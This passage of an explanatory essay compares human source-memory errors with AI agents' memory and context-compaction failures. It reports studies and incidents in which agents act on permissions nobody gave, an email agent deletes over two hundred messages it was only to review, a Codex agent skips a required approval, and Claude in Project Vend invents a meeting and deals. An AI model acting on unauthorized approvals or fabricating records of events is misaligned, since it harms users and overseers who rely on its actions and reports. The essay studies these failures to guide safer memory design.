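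On the shorter lists, Llama 3.3 told its own words from supplied ones slightly better with feedback than without. But with feedback, given one right and one wrong answer, choosing the one it was more confident in would have found the right one only 34% of the time. Ranjan and colleagues attribute this low figure to a difference in how confident the model was about its own words and supplied ones. Among supplied words alone, its confidence had become a better guide. Still, a developer would learn little from asking such a model how sure it was about a source.

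These results may not apply directly to a resumed agent, because the models are small by current standards and single words are much less distinctive than a proposal to delete a table. Ranjan and colleagues suggest that the number of parameters active at one time matters more than the total, because Llama 4, which uses only part of its network for each token, did no better than smaller models. This is a guess based on six models from two families.

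The largest difference is that the experiment had no reset. The earlier conversation was supposed to be in the context window, so the models could have looked back to check whether the user had supplied the word. (Ranjan and colleagues left the context length at the software's default. If that was too short for the longer conversations, some early pairs would have dropped out, and the models could only have guessed.) An agent that has lost its transcript can't look back. The experiment is more relevant to the model that writes the summary, which still has the full transcript.

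### How a proposal becomes an approval

Suppose the shop agent wrote, "The old orders table looks unused. Shall I delete it?" The user replied with a question about shipping costs, and the agent went back to work. As long as these messages are in the context window, the agent can tell from the role labels that it proposed the deletion itself and that the user never agreed to it.

A model then condenses the exchange into line 2. It might infer from the uninterrupted work that the user agreed, much as people who hear that a man dropped a delicate glass pitcher remember hearing that he broke it. The resumed agent that reads line 2 doesn't confuse its own output with the user's, since it has only that sentence and understands it correctly. If there was a source-monitoring error, the summarizer made it before the reset.

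In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often models write such sentences, using much stronger models than the word-pair study. They made 350 pairs of conversations from airline, retail and telecom dialogues. In one version of each pair, the user stated something, such as a preference or a decision. In the other, the same statement came from a source that couldn't decide the matter, and the user never adopted it. In one of the seven types of pair, which matches line 2, an assistant suggests a standing choice that the user neither accepts nor repeats. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then wrote memories of the conversations under seven prompts.

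On average, the models turned 17.8% of the unadopted statements into plain facts, decisions or rules. The rate was 5.2% for GPT-5.5 and 30.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, though GPT-5.5's was lower partly because it stored few of the statements. On average, the models kept another 8.2% with enough of the source to prevent a misunderstanding and left out the remaining 74%. So when they kept a statement, they lost its source about two times in three. These averages combine the seven types of pair, so the rate for suggestions that became decisions could be higher or lower. They also depend on the judgments of another model, which assessed the memories.

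When Zhan and colleagues changed the prompt to mark the statement and require the models to store it, the share stored with too much authority rose to 55.8%. When the prompt also told the models to preserve the speaker, any uncertainty and any endorsement, that share fell to 9.9%, and the models still stored the statement about as often. The models could evidently identify who had said what in most cases, but they hadn't been recording it without that instruction.

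Keeping the source in the wording of the note helped only modestly. Zhan and colleagues gave the models a finished memory and a later task that needed the stored detail. The models took the forbidden action in 50.3% of cases when the memory left out the source, and in 40.5% when it included who had made the statement. Adding a separate label for what the memory could authorize reduced this to 5.8%, even when the wording left out the source. The tasks mostly involved filling in a missing detail, and a model might be more careful about deleting a table. Still, wording such as "the agent proposed deleting the table" seems to be weak protection on its own.

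### Permissions that nobody gave

Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, studied notes that a model must keep up to date. One model, the writer, kept a record of who was allowed to do what in invented cases from procurement, cybersecurity and finance. A second model, the executor, received a request and could rely only on the writer's notes. A hidden ledger held the permissions that people had actually granted.

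When the writer saw the whole history at once, the executor carried out about 1% of the unauthorized requests. When the writer instead updated its previous notes with each new batch of events, the executor carried out 14.9% of them with free-text notes and 27.7% with structured records. In one case, an approver had limited a buyer to ordering lunches from a supplier. A later entry in the purchasing system listed the supplier under lunches and reception refreshments, and the writer extended the permission to refreshments, although nobody had lied to it or attacked it.

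When the structured notes contained a false permission, the executor acted on it in 99.0% of trials. With corrected notes and the same request, it took the forbidden action once in 390 trials. The executors therefore followed the notes reliably even when the notes were wrong, and the agent that inherits line 2 is in the same position.

Cerruti and colleagues also tested what happens when an agent's own activity becomes part of the history. After each request, they added a log line with the executor's decision, and the writer updated its notes from it. In a control condition, the writer received neutral updates equally often. Over three rounds, the writers created 171 permission records that cited only the agent's own log lines, compared with 4 in the control. According to the models that judged the errors, the writers had usually taken an order, a refusal or a request for guidance as a grant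 of permission.

This is the closest experimental match to line 2, since an agent's record of its own conduct became a permission from someone else. Despite the 171 records, unauthorized actions rose by less than three percentage points, while the share of legitimate requests that the executor carried out ended 14.3 points below the control. The cases were synthetic, so the rates may not carry over to real work.

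The remedies had drawbacks or worked only in some settings. Telling the writer to record only what an authorized approver had granted reduced the rate of unauthorized actions from 45.9% to 11.8% in finance, but raised it from 10.5% to 20.4% in cybersecurity, where it led to more malformed updates. Rebuilding the notes from the full history every three batches lowered the average rate to 4.3%. In a smaller procurement test, however, the rate was 2.5% when the rebuild came last and 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed it.

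A coding agent's first compaction resembles the safer condition, because the summarizer has the whole transcript. Later compactions start from the previous summary, so they resemble the riskier condition. If the comparison holds, false approvals should become more common as a job goes through more compactions, even if each summarizer is equally competent. An agent that kept the full transcript on disk could rebuild its notes from it, but it would have to read everything again.

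The software can add to the problem after the model writes the summary. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Code and Codex inserted the summary as a user message in all 1,108 automatic compactions recorded. Line 2 and everything else in the note would then run the same risk as in *RECAP*.

At least one complaint of this general kind comes from ordinary use. In July 2026, a Codex user who had required approval after every stage of a job reported that the agent skipped an approval after a compaction. The user had sent nothing in between and believed that the agent had applied an earlier approval to the current stage. This is one person's interpretation of a screenshot, and the error would be misapplying a real approval rather than inventing one.

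An agent can also act without permission because it has lost a restriction. Cerruti and colleagues mention an email agent that, in February 2026, lost its owner's instruction to ask before acting when its context was compacted. It deleted more than two hundred messages it was only supposed to review. To the owner, this would look much like a false approval, but the agent needn't have invented anything. The approvals heading would have prevented line 2, but it might not prevent this error unless the summarizing prompt also included an instruction to list standing restrictions.

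### Events that never happened

Agents' notes can also contain false observations. *Compaction as Epistemic Failure* describes a Claude Code session in which a script displayed some partial results on the screen, but the system stopped it at its time limit before it had saved its output. The compaction summary recorded the partial results as though those parts of the job had finished successfully, and a later session, using a different model version, treated them as confirmed.

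This is a single case, and part of the summary was accurate. The agent had seen the partial results, but it had not seen the run finish successfully. The summarizer seems to have filled that in. Line 1 of the handoff note could be wrong in the same way if the checkout tests had stopped after 30 of the 48.

In June 2025, Anthropic's *Project Vend* described an experiment in which the company and its partner Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The Decoder reported that the agent, nicknamed Claudius, imagined a business deal with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed out that Sarah didn't exist, Claudius threatened to find another supplier. It later claimed to have signed contracts in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*, and told customers that it would wear a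 blazer and tie to deliver their orders.

After someone mentioned that it was April 1, Claudius attributed its behavior to an April Fool's prank. Its notes described a meeting in which Anthropic's security staff told it about the prank, but no such meeting had taken place. Claudius then went back to normal.

This behavior resembles confabulation, in which a patient may sincerely give a detailed explanation that makes sense of an awkward situation. But sincerity is hard to establish in a model, and there is no sign that Claudius first imagined the meeting and later mistook the thought for a memory. It may simply have written a plausible next entry. The students who "remembered" hearing "sleep" had heard a list of related words, which explains their mistake, and line 2 began with a real proposal, but the security meeting seems to have had no such source.

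The difference matters for prevention. A summarizer required to cite a message for every claim would have trouble supporting line 2, and the same rule might have exposed the error about the meeting. Better speaker labels would help only with line 2, because nobody in the transcript had spoken at the meeting. To the agent that later reads the notes, however, both errors look like ordinary statements about the past.

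Such an agent may still be able to check, because an approval should have left a user message, and a meeting with a security team might have left an email or a calendar entry. A missing record is stronger evidence when the records are more complete. If the software keeps every user message word for word, a missing approval is strong evidence that the user never gave one, but if it keeps only a summary of the messages, the summarizer may have left the approval out.

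## Taking other people's ideas for one's own

Line 4 of the handoff note, "Connection timeout should be 30 seconds", came from a web page, but nothing in the note shows this. An agent that reads it later could easily assume it had worked out the figure itself. People make a similar mistake with one another's jokes, tunes and theories. Psychologists call this cryptomnesia, or unconscious plagiarism. It occurs when someone produces a remembered idea, believing it is new or their own.

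*Sad mood reduces inadvertent plagiarism* distinguishes two errors that the definition covers. If a woman's colleague suggests holding the weekly meeting outdoors, she may later remember the suggestion but think she made it. Or she may forget the suggestion, so that the idea seems new when it comes to her.

Neither error is deliberate plagiarism, because a deliberate plagiarist knows whose idea it is. Nor is either one coincidence, since two people who reach the same idea independently aren't mistaking a memory for a new idea. In source amnesia, a person remembers a fact but not where they learned it, and they may know that it came from somebody else. In cryptomnesia, the person also wrongly believes that the idea is their own. Line 4 is not yet a case of cryptomnesia, because it leaves out the source but doesn't attribute the idea to the agent. The comparable error would occur if the agent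 later told the user that it had determined the timeout itself.

### Helen Keller and George Harrison

In 1891 Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind and eleven years old, wrote a story called "The Frost King". It closely resembled "The Frost Fairies" by Margaret Canby, which someone had probably spelled into her hand a few years earlier. Keller said she had no memory of it. In 1976 a judge, Richard Owen, found that George Harrison had subconsciously copied "My Sweet Lord" from "He's So Fine", a hit for the Chiffons. Harrison later wrote, in a passage quoted on Southern Methodist University's website, that he "wasn't consciously aware of the similarity". His lack of awareness didn't help him in court because, as Rainsford notes in a doctoral thesis on musicians, copyright law makes no exception for unconscious plagiarism.

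Both of them may have been sincere, but the cases can't establish that cryptomnesia exists. Plagiarism Today's *Is Cryptomnesia Real?* (2018) notes that there are almost always other explanations. Harrison might have come up with a short run of notes by himself, or he might have known where it came from. Plagiarism Today's *Plagiarism Taboo Topics* adds that cryptomnesia is easy to fake, and that it is an unlikely explanation when somebody has copied a long passage word for word. To rule out the alternatives, one would have to know exactly what the person had heard, who said it first, and how often people arrive at the same thing without hearing it.

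### Brown and Murphy's three stages

In 1989, Alan Brown and Dana Murphy of Southern Methodist University published a method that supplies this information. Students in groups of four took turns naming examples of categories such as sports, musical instruments, clothes and four-legged animals, until each had named four per category. Each student then tried to write down their own examples (the recall-own task). Finally, they had to produce further examples that nobody in the group had given (the generate-new task).

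According to Plagiarism Today, participants took other people's ideas for their own in 3 to 9% of cases. Elliman's *Understanding Unconscious Plagiarism* (2009) gives 9% as the rate for the generate-new task. The error sounds much more common when measured by how many participants made it at least once. The psychologist Ronald Kellogg, quoted in The Marginalian's *The Psychology of Cryptomnesia*, reports that 75% of participants plagiarized at least one item in the recall-own task and 70% in the generate-new task.

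The two sets of figures are compatible because one counts responses and the other counts people. If a student gives 16 answers, four for each of four categories, and each answer has an 8% chance of being someone else's, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.92¹⁶, or about 74%, so most people make the error at least once even though few of their answers are errors.

Some of these matches would occur without any memory of the group, since many people asked to name a four-legged animal will say "dog". Brown and Murphy therefore gave the tests to people who had skipped the first stage, and scored their answers as if they had attended it. Lange and Hollins (2017), in *Simulating performance in unconscious plagiarism*, report that these people still made many "source errors". The real participants' rates were higher than this baseline, but chance accounts for a good deal of the raw percentages.

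Lange and Hollins analyzed data from 37 people who had taken turns with a partner at forming letters and other shapes with their bodies, and who returned the next day to repeat either their own poses or their partner's. They then simulated participants who remembered nothing and guessed, choosing common poses more often than rare ones. The simulated participants made about as many source errors as the real ones, but did not match their numbers of correct answers or of poses that neither partner had made. A count of source errors alone is therefore weak evidence of misattributed memories, and researchers need to look at the correct answers as well.

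Another weakness of the original method is that participants had to give a fixed number of answers. Hollins, Lange and colleagues (2016), in *Giving and stealing ideas in memory*, point out that someone who remembers only three of her own items may add a fourth that she knows is probably wrong. But people still plagiarize when they can leave blanks. Brédart, Lampinen and Defeldre (2003), in *Phenomenal characteristics of cryptomnesia*, did not require a fixed number of answers. Their participants were less confident about plagiarized answers than about correct ones, but still felt highly certain about a large proportion of the plagiarized answers, so those answers can't all have been guesses added to fill out a list.

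In *Eliciting cryptomnesia*, Marsh and Bower (1993) found substantially more plagiarism with a different task. Participants took turns with a "computer partner" to find words in four word-search puzzles, then tried to recall their own words and find new ones. How often they plagiarized depended on the delay and on how thoroughly they had processed the words. The puzzles may have produced more errors because a person who sees the computer's word can trace it in the letters, which is much like finding it, though this is a guess. The experiment shows that people can mistake a machine's ideas for their own, as well as other people's.

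### Why the two tasks go wrong differently

Marsh and Bower explained both kinds of error by memory strength. In their model, people's own ideas are strongest on average, a partner's ideas are weaker, and new ideas are weakest. People call an idea their own if its strength is above an upper threshold, new if it is below a lower one, and their partner's if it is in between.

An unusually strong memory of a partner's idea can therefore lead a person to claim it in the recall-own task, while an unusually weak one can lead them to offer the idea as new because they don't recognize it. Marsh and Landau tested this in 1995 by measuring how quickly participants recognized letter strings as words, since people respond faster to words that are active in memory. Participants responded faster to the partner's words that they later claimed in the recall-own task than to those that they later offered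 as new.

The recall-own task also requires people to decide who produced an idea, whereas the generate-new task only requires them to notice that the idea is old. They may not think to check this while they are inventing ideas. Elliman describes experiments by Marsh, Landau and Hicks in which time pressure increased plagiarism in the generate-new task, while an instruction to monitor sources carefully reduced it.

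The source's reputation also affects how often people plagiarize when they try to think of new ideas, but not when they try to recall their own. Bink and colleagues gave people suggestions for reducing traffic accidents, attributing each one to town planners for some participants and to students for others. When the participants later had to think of new suggestions, they plagiarized 13% of the time from the planners and 8% from the students. In a 2009 experiment by Perfect, Field and Jones, a partner's supposed expertise likewise affected the generate-new task but not the recall-own task. Perhaps people are more tempted to offer an idea that seems good, but no more likely to mistake it for their own.

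### Improving an idea and only imagining it

People accused of plagiarism in real life have usually thought about an idea and developed it, rather than just heard it once. Stark, Perfect and Newstead (2005), in *When elaboration leads to appropriation*, added this kind of elaboration to Brown and Murphy's method. Groups of four invented unusual uses for everyday objects. The participants then thought of improvements to a quarter of the ideas, imagined and rated another quarter, heard another quarter a second time, and did nothing further with the rest.

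A week later, improving and imagining had helped people equally to recall their own ideas, but only improving led them to claim more of other people's. If claims depended on memory strength alone, imagining should have increased them too. In a second experiment, Stark and colleagues offered money for avoiding plagiarism and found the same pattern. Elliman reports that 75% of participants in that experiment still made at least one error in the recall-own task, 92% made at least one in the generate-new task, and nobody earned the reward.

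The source-monitoring framework may explain why people who improve someone else's idea later mistake it for their own. Thinking of improvements takes much the same mental work as having the idea, so it leaves similar memories. Someone who hears the suggestion to use a brick as a doorstop, and works out how to carve and paint it, will later remember that creative work and may take it as a sign that the idea was hers. Imagining the brick leaves mainly a visual memory, which is less like the memory of having an idea.

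Improving an idea also changes its content, though, and that change could be why people later claim the idea as their own. Perfect and Stark (2012), in *Unconscious Plagiarism in Recall*, review two earlier attempts to rule this out. In one, participants imagined ideas that someone else had already improved. These ideas were just as detailed, but participants claimed them no more often than untouched ones. In the other, participants saw arbitrary ratings of their group's ideas and were told that the ratings came from judges. How often people later claimed an idea depended on the number of improvements but not on the rating.

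The remaining possible explanation was personal relevance. Someone who improves the doorstop may picture it in her own hallway, in colors she likes, and later conclude from these details that it was her idea. Perfect and Stark tested this in two experiments. In one, 27 students devised uses for objects, and in the other, 29 suggested improvements to university and city life. The students had to improve some ideas so that they themselves would be more likely to use them, and others so that a person over 65 would. The table shows what percentage of the ideas they later recalled as their own were really someone else's.

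| What the student had done with the idea | Uses for objects | University and city life |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 15.6% | 26.8% |
| Imagined it | 15.6% | 21.7% |
| Improved it for their own use | 36.6% | 41.5% |
| Improved it for an older person | 36.2% | 41.1% |

Students were just as likely to claim an idea as their own after improving it for someone else, so the cause seems to be the act of improving the idea, not its personal relevance.

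These percentages are high partly because the students recalled so few ideas of their own. In the first experiment, each student improved 12 ideas from other people for their own use and later claimed an average of 1.37 of them (11%) as their own. They claimed 2% of the ideas they had done nothing with. Improving ideas twice makes the effect worse, and Perfect and Stark report that it can lead to as many as 13 times the usual number of plagiarized ideas.

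In the generate-new task, by contrast, improving an idea does not increase plagiarism and sometimes reduces it. To avoid plagiarism in this task, a person only needs to recognize that an idea is old, and someone who has worked on the doorstop is more likely to recognize it.

### People also give their own ideas away

Some psychologists call the error "kleptomnesia", which makes it sound self-serving. A recall-own task can't show whether people's mistakes about who had an idea generally favour themselves, because it only detects people claiming ideas that weren't theirs. Someone who mistakes her own idea for her partner's leaves it out, so she appears to have forgotten it.

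Hollins and colleagues therefore asked people to recall their partner's ideas as well. In the first experiment, 40 students in pairs took turns saying words that began with two given letters, then did Sudoku puzzles for three minutes. When they listed their own words, 6.5% of what they wrote was their partner's. When they listed their partner's words, 17.4% was their own. A second experiment used longer delays and categories such as fruit and furniture. The corresponding rates were 5.7% and 16.3% after a day, and 13.4% and 30.6% after a week.

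This apparent bias toward generosity largely disappears when the errors are counted by who had the idea. In the first experiment, students credited their partner with 11.3% of the recalled words that were their own, and credited themselves with 16.9% of the recalled words that were their partner's. The difference was not statistically reliable, either in that experiment or in a follow-up in which people sorted everything they remembered into two columns.

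The two ways of counting differ because people remember more of their own ideas. In the last experiment, Hollins and colleagues asked participants to write down everything that came to mind and mark what didn't belong. People trying to recall their partner's ideas wrote down an average of about 41 of their own and 35 of their partner's. They correctly marked most of their own, but the ones they missed made up a large share of the short list that remained. They were also less strict when recalling a partner's ideas and accepted more items that nobody had said, as the "it had to be you" bias would predict.

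People also mistake their own ideas for other people's, and which error is more common varies. In the 2009 experiment by Perfect, Field and Jones, people gave away their own ideas more often than they took others', but the pattern reversed for ideas they had improved. Lange and Hollins found no reliable difference for poses. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that people misremember in order to flatter themselves. Famous cases give a different impression, but an artist who mistakenly credits his own tune to somebody else is unlikely to end up in court, and Hollins and colleagues know of no reported case of that mistake.

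### How a web page turns into the agent's own words

When the shop agent opened the web page, the page's text arrived labeled as a tool result, with an address and in the page author's wording. Compaction can remove all three. The summarizing model writes down what seems useful in its own words, so the 30-second figure may then appear next to the results of tests the agent ran itself, in the same style and under the same label.

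The closest human experiment may be a 1988 study by Wicklund, Reuter and Schiffmann, which Elliman summarizes. They had people translate or summarize simple but unfamiliar ideas, then measured how far participants claimed to have known the ideas already. The more the work seemed to put an idea into a new form, the stronger the claims were. Compaction also puts other people's ideas into a new form, so a resumed agent might claim them too.

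If a resumed agent claimed someone else's idea as its own, the cause would probably differ from the human one. A person who has improved someone's idea may still remember hearing it, but she gives more weight to the memory of her own work. The agent remembers neither the page it read nor the work of summarizing it. It could mistake the source only because its notes no longer contain evidence of where the idea came from.

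The two explanations lead to different predictions about whether it matters who does the rewriting. People did not claim ideas more often when somebody else had improved them. For a resumed agent, a summary by another model should hide that an idea came from a web page just as well as its own summary would, unless the agent can recognize its own phrasing. Repetition should also have different effects. Each round of improvement gives a person more creative work to remember, whereas further compactions of an agent's notes matter only for the sources the notes still include.

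Experiments on models support one part of this account, the loss of the source. The models that Zhan and colleagues tested usually dropped the source of an unadopted statement when they stored it, although the rate could differ for web pages. There is less evidence that a model would then present the material as its own. In the word-pair study by Ranjan and colleagues, models sometimes labelled supplied words as their own, but most of the models may have been guessing, and the study did not include a reset.

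A resumed agent might read line 4 and believe it had worked out the timeout, but this is conjecture. It might just as well say that it doesn't know where the figure came from. If the developer has introduced the notes as "written by you", the agent may truthfully reply that it wrote line 4. A user could easily take this to mean that the agent had tested the connection and chosen 30 seconds, but the agent could have written the line without being the source of the figure.

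A direct test could adapt the human design. An agent would do a job in which half of the settings came from its own measurements and half from web pages. Before the reset, the software would store some settings in their original wording, some rewritten by the same model, and some rewritten by another. After the reset, some resumed agents would list the settings they had determined themselves, and others would list those that came from outside. Both questions are needed because people who don't remember a source may guess in whichever direction the task suggests, a possibility that *Testing alternate accounts of unconscious plagiarism* examines. The notes should also include a few settings from neither source, to measure guessing.

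If rewriting only removes evidence, it shouldn't matter which model did it. If agents claimed more of the settings as their own when their own model had rewritten them, something in the agents might be having the same effect as remembered effort has in people. They might also have recognized the style and wrongly concluded that the settings were theirs.

Losing the source of line 4 causes practical problems, whatever the agent believes about the line. The figure may apply only to the software version the page described, and an agent that thinks it measured the timeout has no reason to look for a page. Someone could also mislead the agent by putting a false claim on a web page. If the claim reached the notes in the same way, it would look like one of the agent's own conclusions.

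Offering people money did not stop them from claiming someone else's idea as their own after they had improved it. This error should be easier to prevent in a summarizing model, because the model can copy the source page's address next to the claim.

### Repeating an old idea as if it were new

The generate-new error needs a separate prediction. People who make this error often have some memory of the old idea that more care would bring out. More care can't help a resumed agent whose notes omit an idea, because the idea is nowhere in its context window. The agent is like the people who took Brown and Murphy's tests without attending the first stage. They repeated the group's examples only because they would have thought of them anyway, so the agent should repeat an omitted idea about as often as it would have thought of it anyway.

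That could be quite often, because the same model is working on the same job. Take an invented case in which there are five possible fixes for a slow checkout page, and the model chooses them with probabilities of 50%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 10%. The first session tries one of them, it fails, and the notes don't mention it. If the resumed agent chooses with the same probabilities, the chance that it picks the same fix is

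0.5² + 0.2² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.32

A colleague who had the same options but reversed preferences for the first two fixes would repeat the failed attempt only 23% of the time (2 × 0.5 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.1²). A model that always chose the same fix would repeat the failed attempt every time.

Agents will probably differ from people in whose ideas they repeat. Kellogg notes that Brown and Murphy's participants rarely offered their own earlier items as new, and that nearly all the items they repeated came from other students. People remember what they produced, which protects them from repeating themselves. A resumed agent has lost that protection, and it is more likely to repeat its own earlier ideas than anyone else's.

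This explanation fits Saha's agent, which audited finished files again after its record of progress broke down, but not Helwig's, which kept proposing a subsystem that already existed. Helwig's agent had the design documents in context but didn't use them, so it is more like the people who plagiarized because they were busy inventing and didn't check.

An instruction to search the design documents before proposing anything might have helped Helwig's agent, just as the instruction to monitor sources helped people. But it would not help with the failed checkout fix unless a record of the attempt survived somewhere the agent could search. A summary of only the current plan will usually omit such attempts, so the summarizing prompt would need an instruction to record what the agent tried and rejected as well as what it decided to do.

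## Remembering a claim but not its basis

People who forget where they heard a claim lose their best guide to how far to trust it, even if they don't mistake the idea for their own. Line 3 of the handoff note, "The report-mailer service is unused", has the same gap, because it leaves out both the agent's quick search of the code and its "probably".

### Facts without a source

In 1911 the psychologist Édouard Claparède read a story to a woman with severe amnesia. A few minutes later she could recall some of the details, but she denied that anyone had read to her and thought the details had entered her mind by chance. This is called source amnesia, a term Schacter (1991) attributes to Evans and Thorn.

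Later cases followed the same pattern. One young man with a head injury learned little-known facts, for example that Theodore Roosevelt held the world record for shaking hands. Twenty minutes later he still knew more than half of them, but he remembered the source of only 11% of those. Usually he said he had guessed, or had read the answer in a newspaper or magazine. These studies had only one experimenter, though, so a patient who forgot the source couldn't make the milder mistake of naming the wrong person.

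Schacter, Harbluk and McLachlan (1984), in *Retrieval without Recollection*, therefore used two sources. Each of eight patients with severe memory disorders sat between a man and a woman. Either the man or the woman asked a question the patient couldn't have known the answer to, such as what job Bob Hope's father had, and then supplied an invented answer (fireman). The question came up again after one or four others, each taking about 30 seconds. If the patient gave the invented answer, the experimenters asked how the patient knew it.

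The patients recalled 36% of the answers after one intervening question and 24% after four. For nearly 40% of the answers they recalled, they didn't remember that either experimenter had told them. Most often they said they were guessing or had worked the answer out from what they knew about the person. In 30% of these cases they made up a source. One patient recalled that Henry Fonda was allergic to cats and said she had learned it from a newspaper article. The patients also gave sensible sources, such as school or television, for all their answers to ten easy questions about famous people, so they understood what the experimenters were asking.

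Schacter and colleagues use "source forgetting" for cases where someone remembers that one of two experimenters supplied a fact but names the wrong experimenter, and "source amnesia" for cases where someone doesn't remember that either of them did. Healthy people easily make the first error. In an earlier experiment by Brown, Deffenbacher and Sturgill, students saw photographs of faces in two rooms. Two days later they recognized 96% of the faces but chose the right room only 58% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%.

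To test whether source amnesia is just a result of weak memory, Schacter and colleagues read 54 invented facts to 24 students. The students recalled 55% after 20 minutes and 31% after a week, when their recall was about as poor as the patients' had been after a minute or two. They often confused the two experimenters, but unlike the patients, they rarely forgot that they had heard the facts from one of them. Weak memory alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the patients' source amnesia.

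Shimamura and Squire (1987) came to a similar conclusion by comparing amnesic patients. They taught the patients obscure facts and found that those with the worst memory for the facts did not necessarily have the worst source amnesia. Other researchers have linked the loss of sources to damage in the frontal lobes, which fits their role in checking memories. The evidence is mixed, however, because some patients with damage around the hippocampus are about equally bad at remembering facts and sources.

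A resumed agent knows where it read line 3, because the note is in its context window, but it doesn't know what the note was based on. If a user asks how it knows that the mailer is unused, it can truthfully reply that it read this in its notes, but that answer doesn't help the user decide whether to believe the claim.

### When the source was the reason for doubt

Forgetting a source does the most harm when the source was a reason not to believe something. Jacoby, Kelley, Brown and Jasechko (1989) demonstrated this in *Becoming Famous Overnight*. Participants read a list of names, such as Sebastian Weisdorf, and knew that nobody on the list was famous. They then judged which names were famous in a longer list that mixed the names they had read with new obscure names and the names of real celebrities.

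Participants tested immediately were less likely to call Weisdorf famous than to call a new obscure name famous. They remembered his name from the first list, so they knew he wasn't. Participants tested the next day were more likely to call him famous. His name still seemed familiar, but they no longer remembered why, and fame was a reasonable explanation. In another 1989 paper, Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley produced the error without the delay by distracting people while they read the names.

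The sleeper effect is a similar change in how persuasive a message is. Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave students articles and attributed them to either trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. They told some students that an article about atomic submarines came from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and told others that it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. At first the articles attributed to trustworthy sources changed more opinions, but four weeks later this advantage had disappeared. Kelman and Hovland (1953) found that reminding people of the source brought the difference back. People evidently still had some memory of the source but had stopped connecting it with the message.

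In the strict sense, a sleeper effect occurs only when a discredited message becomes more persuasive over time, not when it just loses influence more slowly than a trusted one. Researchers struggled to reproduce this. In 1988 Pratkanis, Greenwald, Leippe and Baumgardner reported 16 experiments and a replication of an earlier one. They obtained the effect reliably when participants noted the main arguments, learned only afterwards that the message was unreliable, and then immediately rated how trustworthy its author was. They proposed that the warning and the message start out about equally strong, but the warning's influence fades faster. A warning that comes first may work better because people discount the arguments as they read them. A 2004 meta-analysis by Kumkale and Albarracín also found a stronger effect when the warning came after the message, and when both the message and the warning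 had a strong initial impact.

The sleeper effect is thus less general than its reputation suggests. The text of a saved note doesn't fade, so anyone who expects an agent to show the effect must also explain what would. The agent's equivalent of forgetting a warning is losing the word "probably" when something rewrites the note.

### How a remark becomes a stored fact

In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) examined this rewriting in two memory products, mem0 and LangMem. Both use a language model to extract facts from a conversation and save them for later sessions. In one test, a user complained about a broken coffee machine and added in passing that Alice had "made admin last Friday". mem0 stored "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026." A second agent, which controlled access to documents and systems, then received the stored memory and handled requests from Alice, who was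 actually a viewer, the lowest of four levels.

By Kwon's count, both products turned such remarks into freestanding facts every time, while a store that kept the user's words verbatim never did. These results are less informative than they look. Kwon calls the remarks hedged, but the ones listed are just casual, and none contains a word like "probably". Kwon also counted whether the record still showed that someone had made the claim, and the verbatim store was almost certain to pass because it put "user:" in front of every remark.

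A smaller test of a third product, Zep, did use real hedges. Zep turned "rumor has it" into a flat statement for 11 of 12 people, but never did this with "probably". It also kept the original remark alongside. Zhan and colleagues found a much lower rate with other prompts and other kinds of statement. So summarizers do lose hedges and sources, but no single rate applies to all of them.

### Agents acted on the wording

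To test how the loss affects later decisions, Kwon skipped the memory products and put differently worded versions of the false claim directly into the agent's prompt. The table shows the percentage of requests that each model wrongly granted.

| Wording of the claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's clearance is admin | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
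| The same, stated by "a user" | 81% | 47% | 79% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, from a forged "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Alice is probably an admin | 0% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 24% |
| Rumor has it that she is | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| "A user thinks" that she is | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Recorded but never verified | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The repeated 81% reflects the mix of requests in the test. Given a flat statement, the agents granted everything an admin is allowed and refused only what required an owner. Naming an ordinary user as the source clearly affected only one model, and a forged official source was no more persuasive than no source. The agents were not simply inclined to say yes, since the three models Kwon tested refused requests they should have granted when Alice really was an admin and the note flatly described her as a viewer.

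Some hedges had little effect on whether models granted requests. Given "Alice is reportedly an admin", four of the five models granted requests as often as they did given the flat statement, and Llama granted 68%. Kwon also read the reasons three models gave for their decisions. GPT-4o mini and Llama never mentioned the doubt in "reportedly" when they granted a request. Sonnet mentioned it in 18 of 19 cases and granted the request anyway, so noticing a weak source doesn't guarantee caution. GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the study, granted only 5% of requests across three hearsay wordings, but its smaller version granted 41%.

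The effect of "probably" also depended on the task. In a second setting, an agent approved expenses from a budget that its memory overstated. The source again made no difference. Sonnet wrongly approved 33% of expenses when the memory included "probably" and 38% when it stated the figure flatly. Sonnet showed almost none of the caution it had shown about Alice, perhaps because a budget seems less sensitive than access rights.

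For line 3, these results suggest that dropping "probably" could determine whether the agent checks the mailer or deletes it, and that "reportedly unused" might be no safer than "unused".

### A role that had lapsed

A note can also be accurate when the agent writes it and become false later. Kwon wrote conversations in which Alice had been an admin and later lost the role. When the conversation included the change, both memory products, mem0 and LangMem, updated the memory, and the agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, granted none of 16 requests. When the change happened in a session the product never received, the agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with mem0's record and 12 of 16 with LangMem's.

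The products therefore handled a correction well when it came after the claim, the order most likely to produce a sleeper effect in people, but failed when the correction never reached them. mem0's record gave the date of the promotion but didn't show whether anyone had confirmed the role since.

### Warnings without anything to check

One remedy is to mark doubtful memories. With mem0's records, an "unverified" tag reduced wrong grants from 72% to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model. In a separate test with a stale clearance, the tag did not change how many requests GPT-4o mini and Qwen granted. When the memory was right, the tag also led some agents to refer requests to a human that they could have decided themselves. Haiku did this 74% of the time and Qwen never did.

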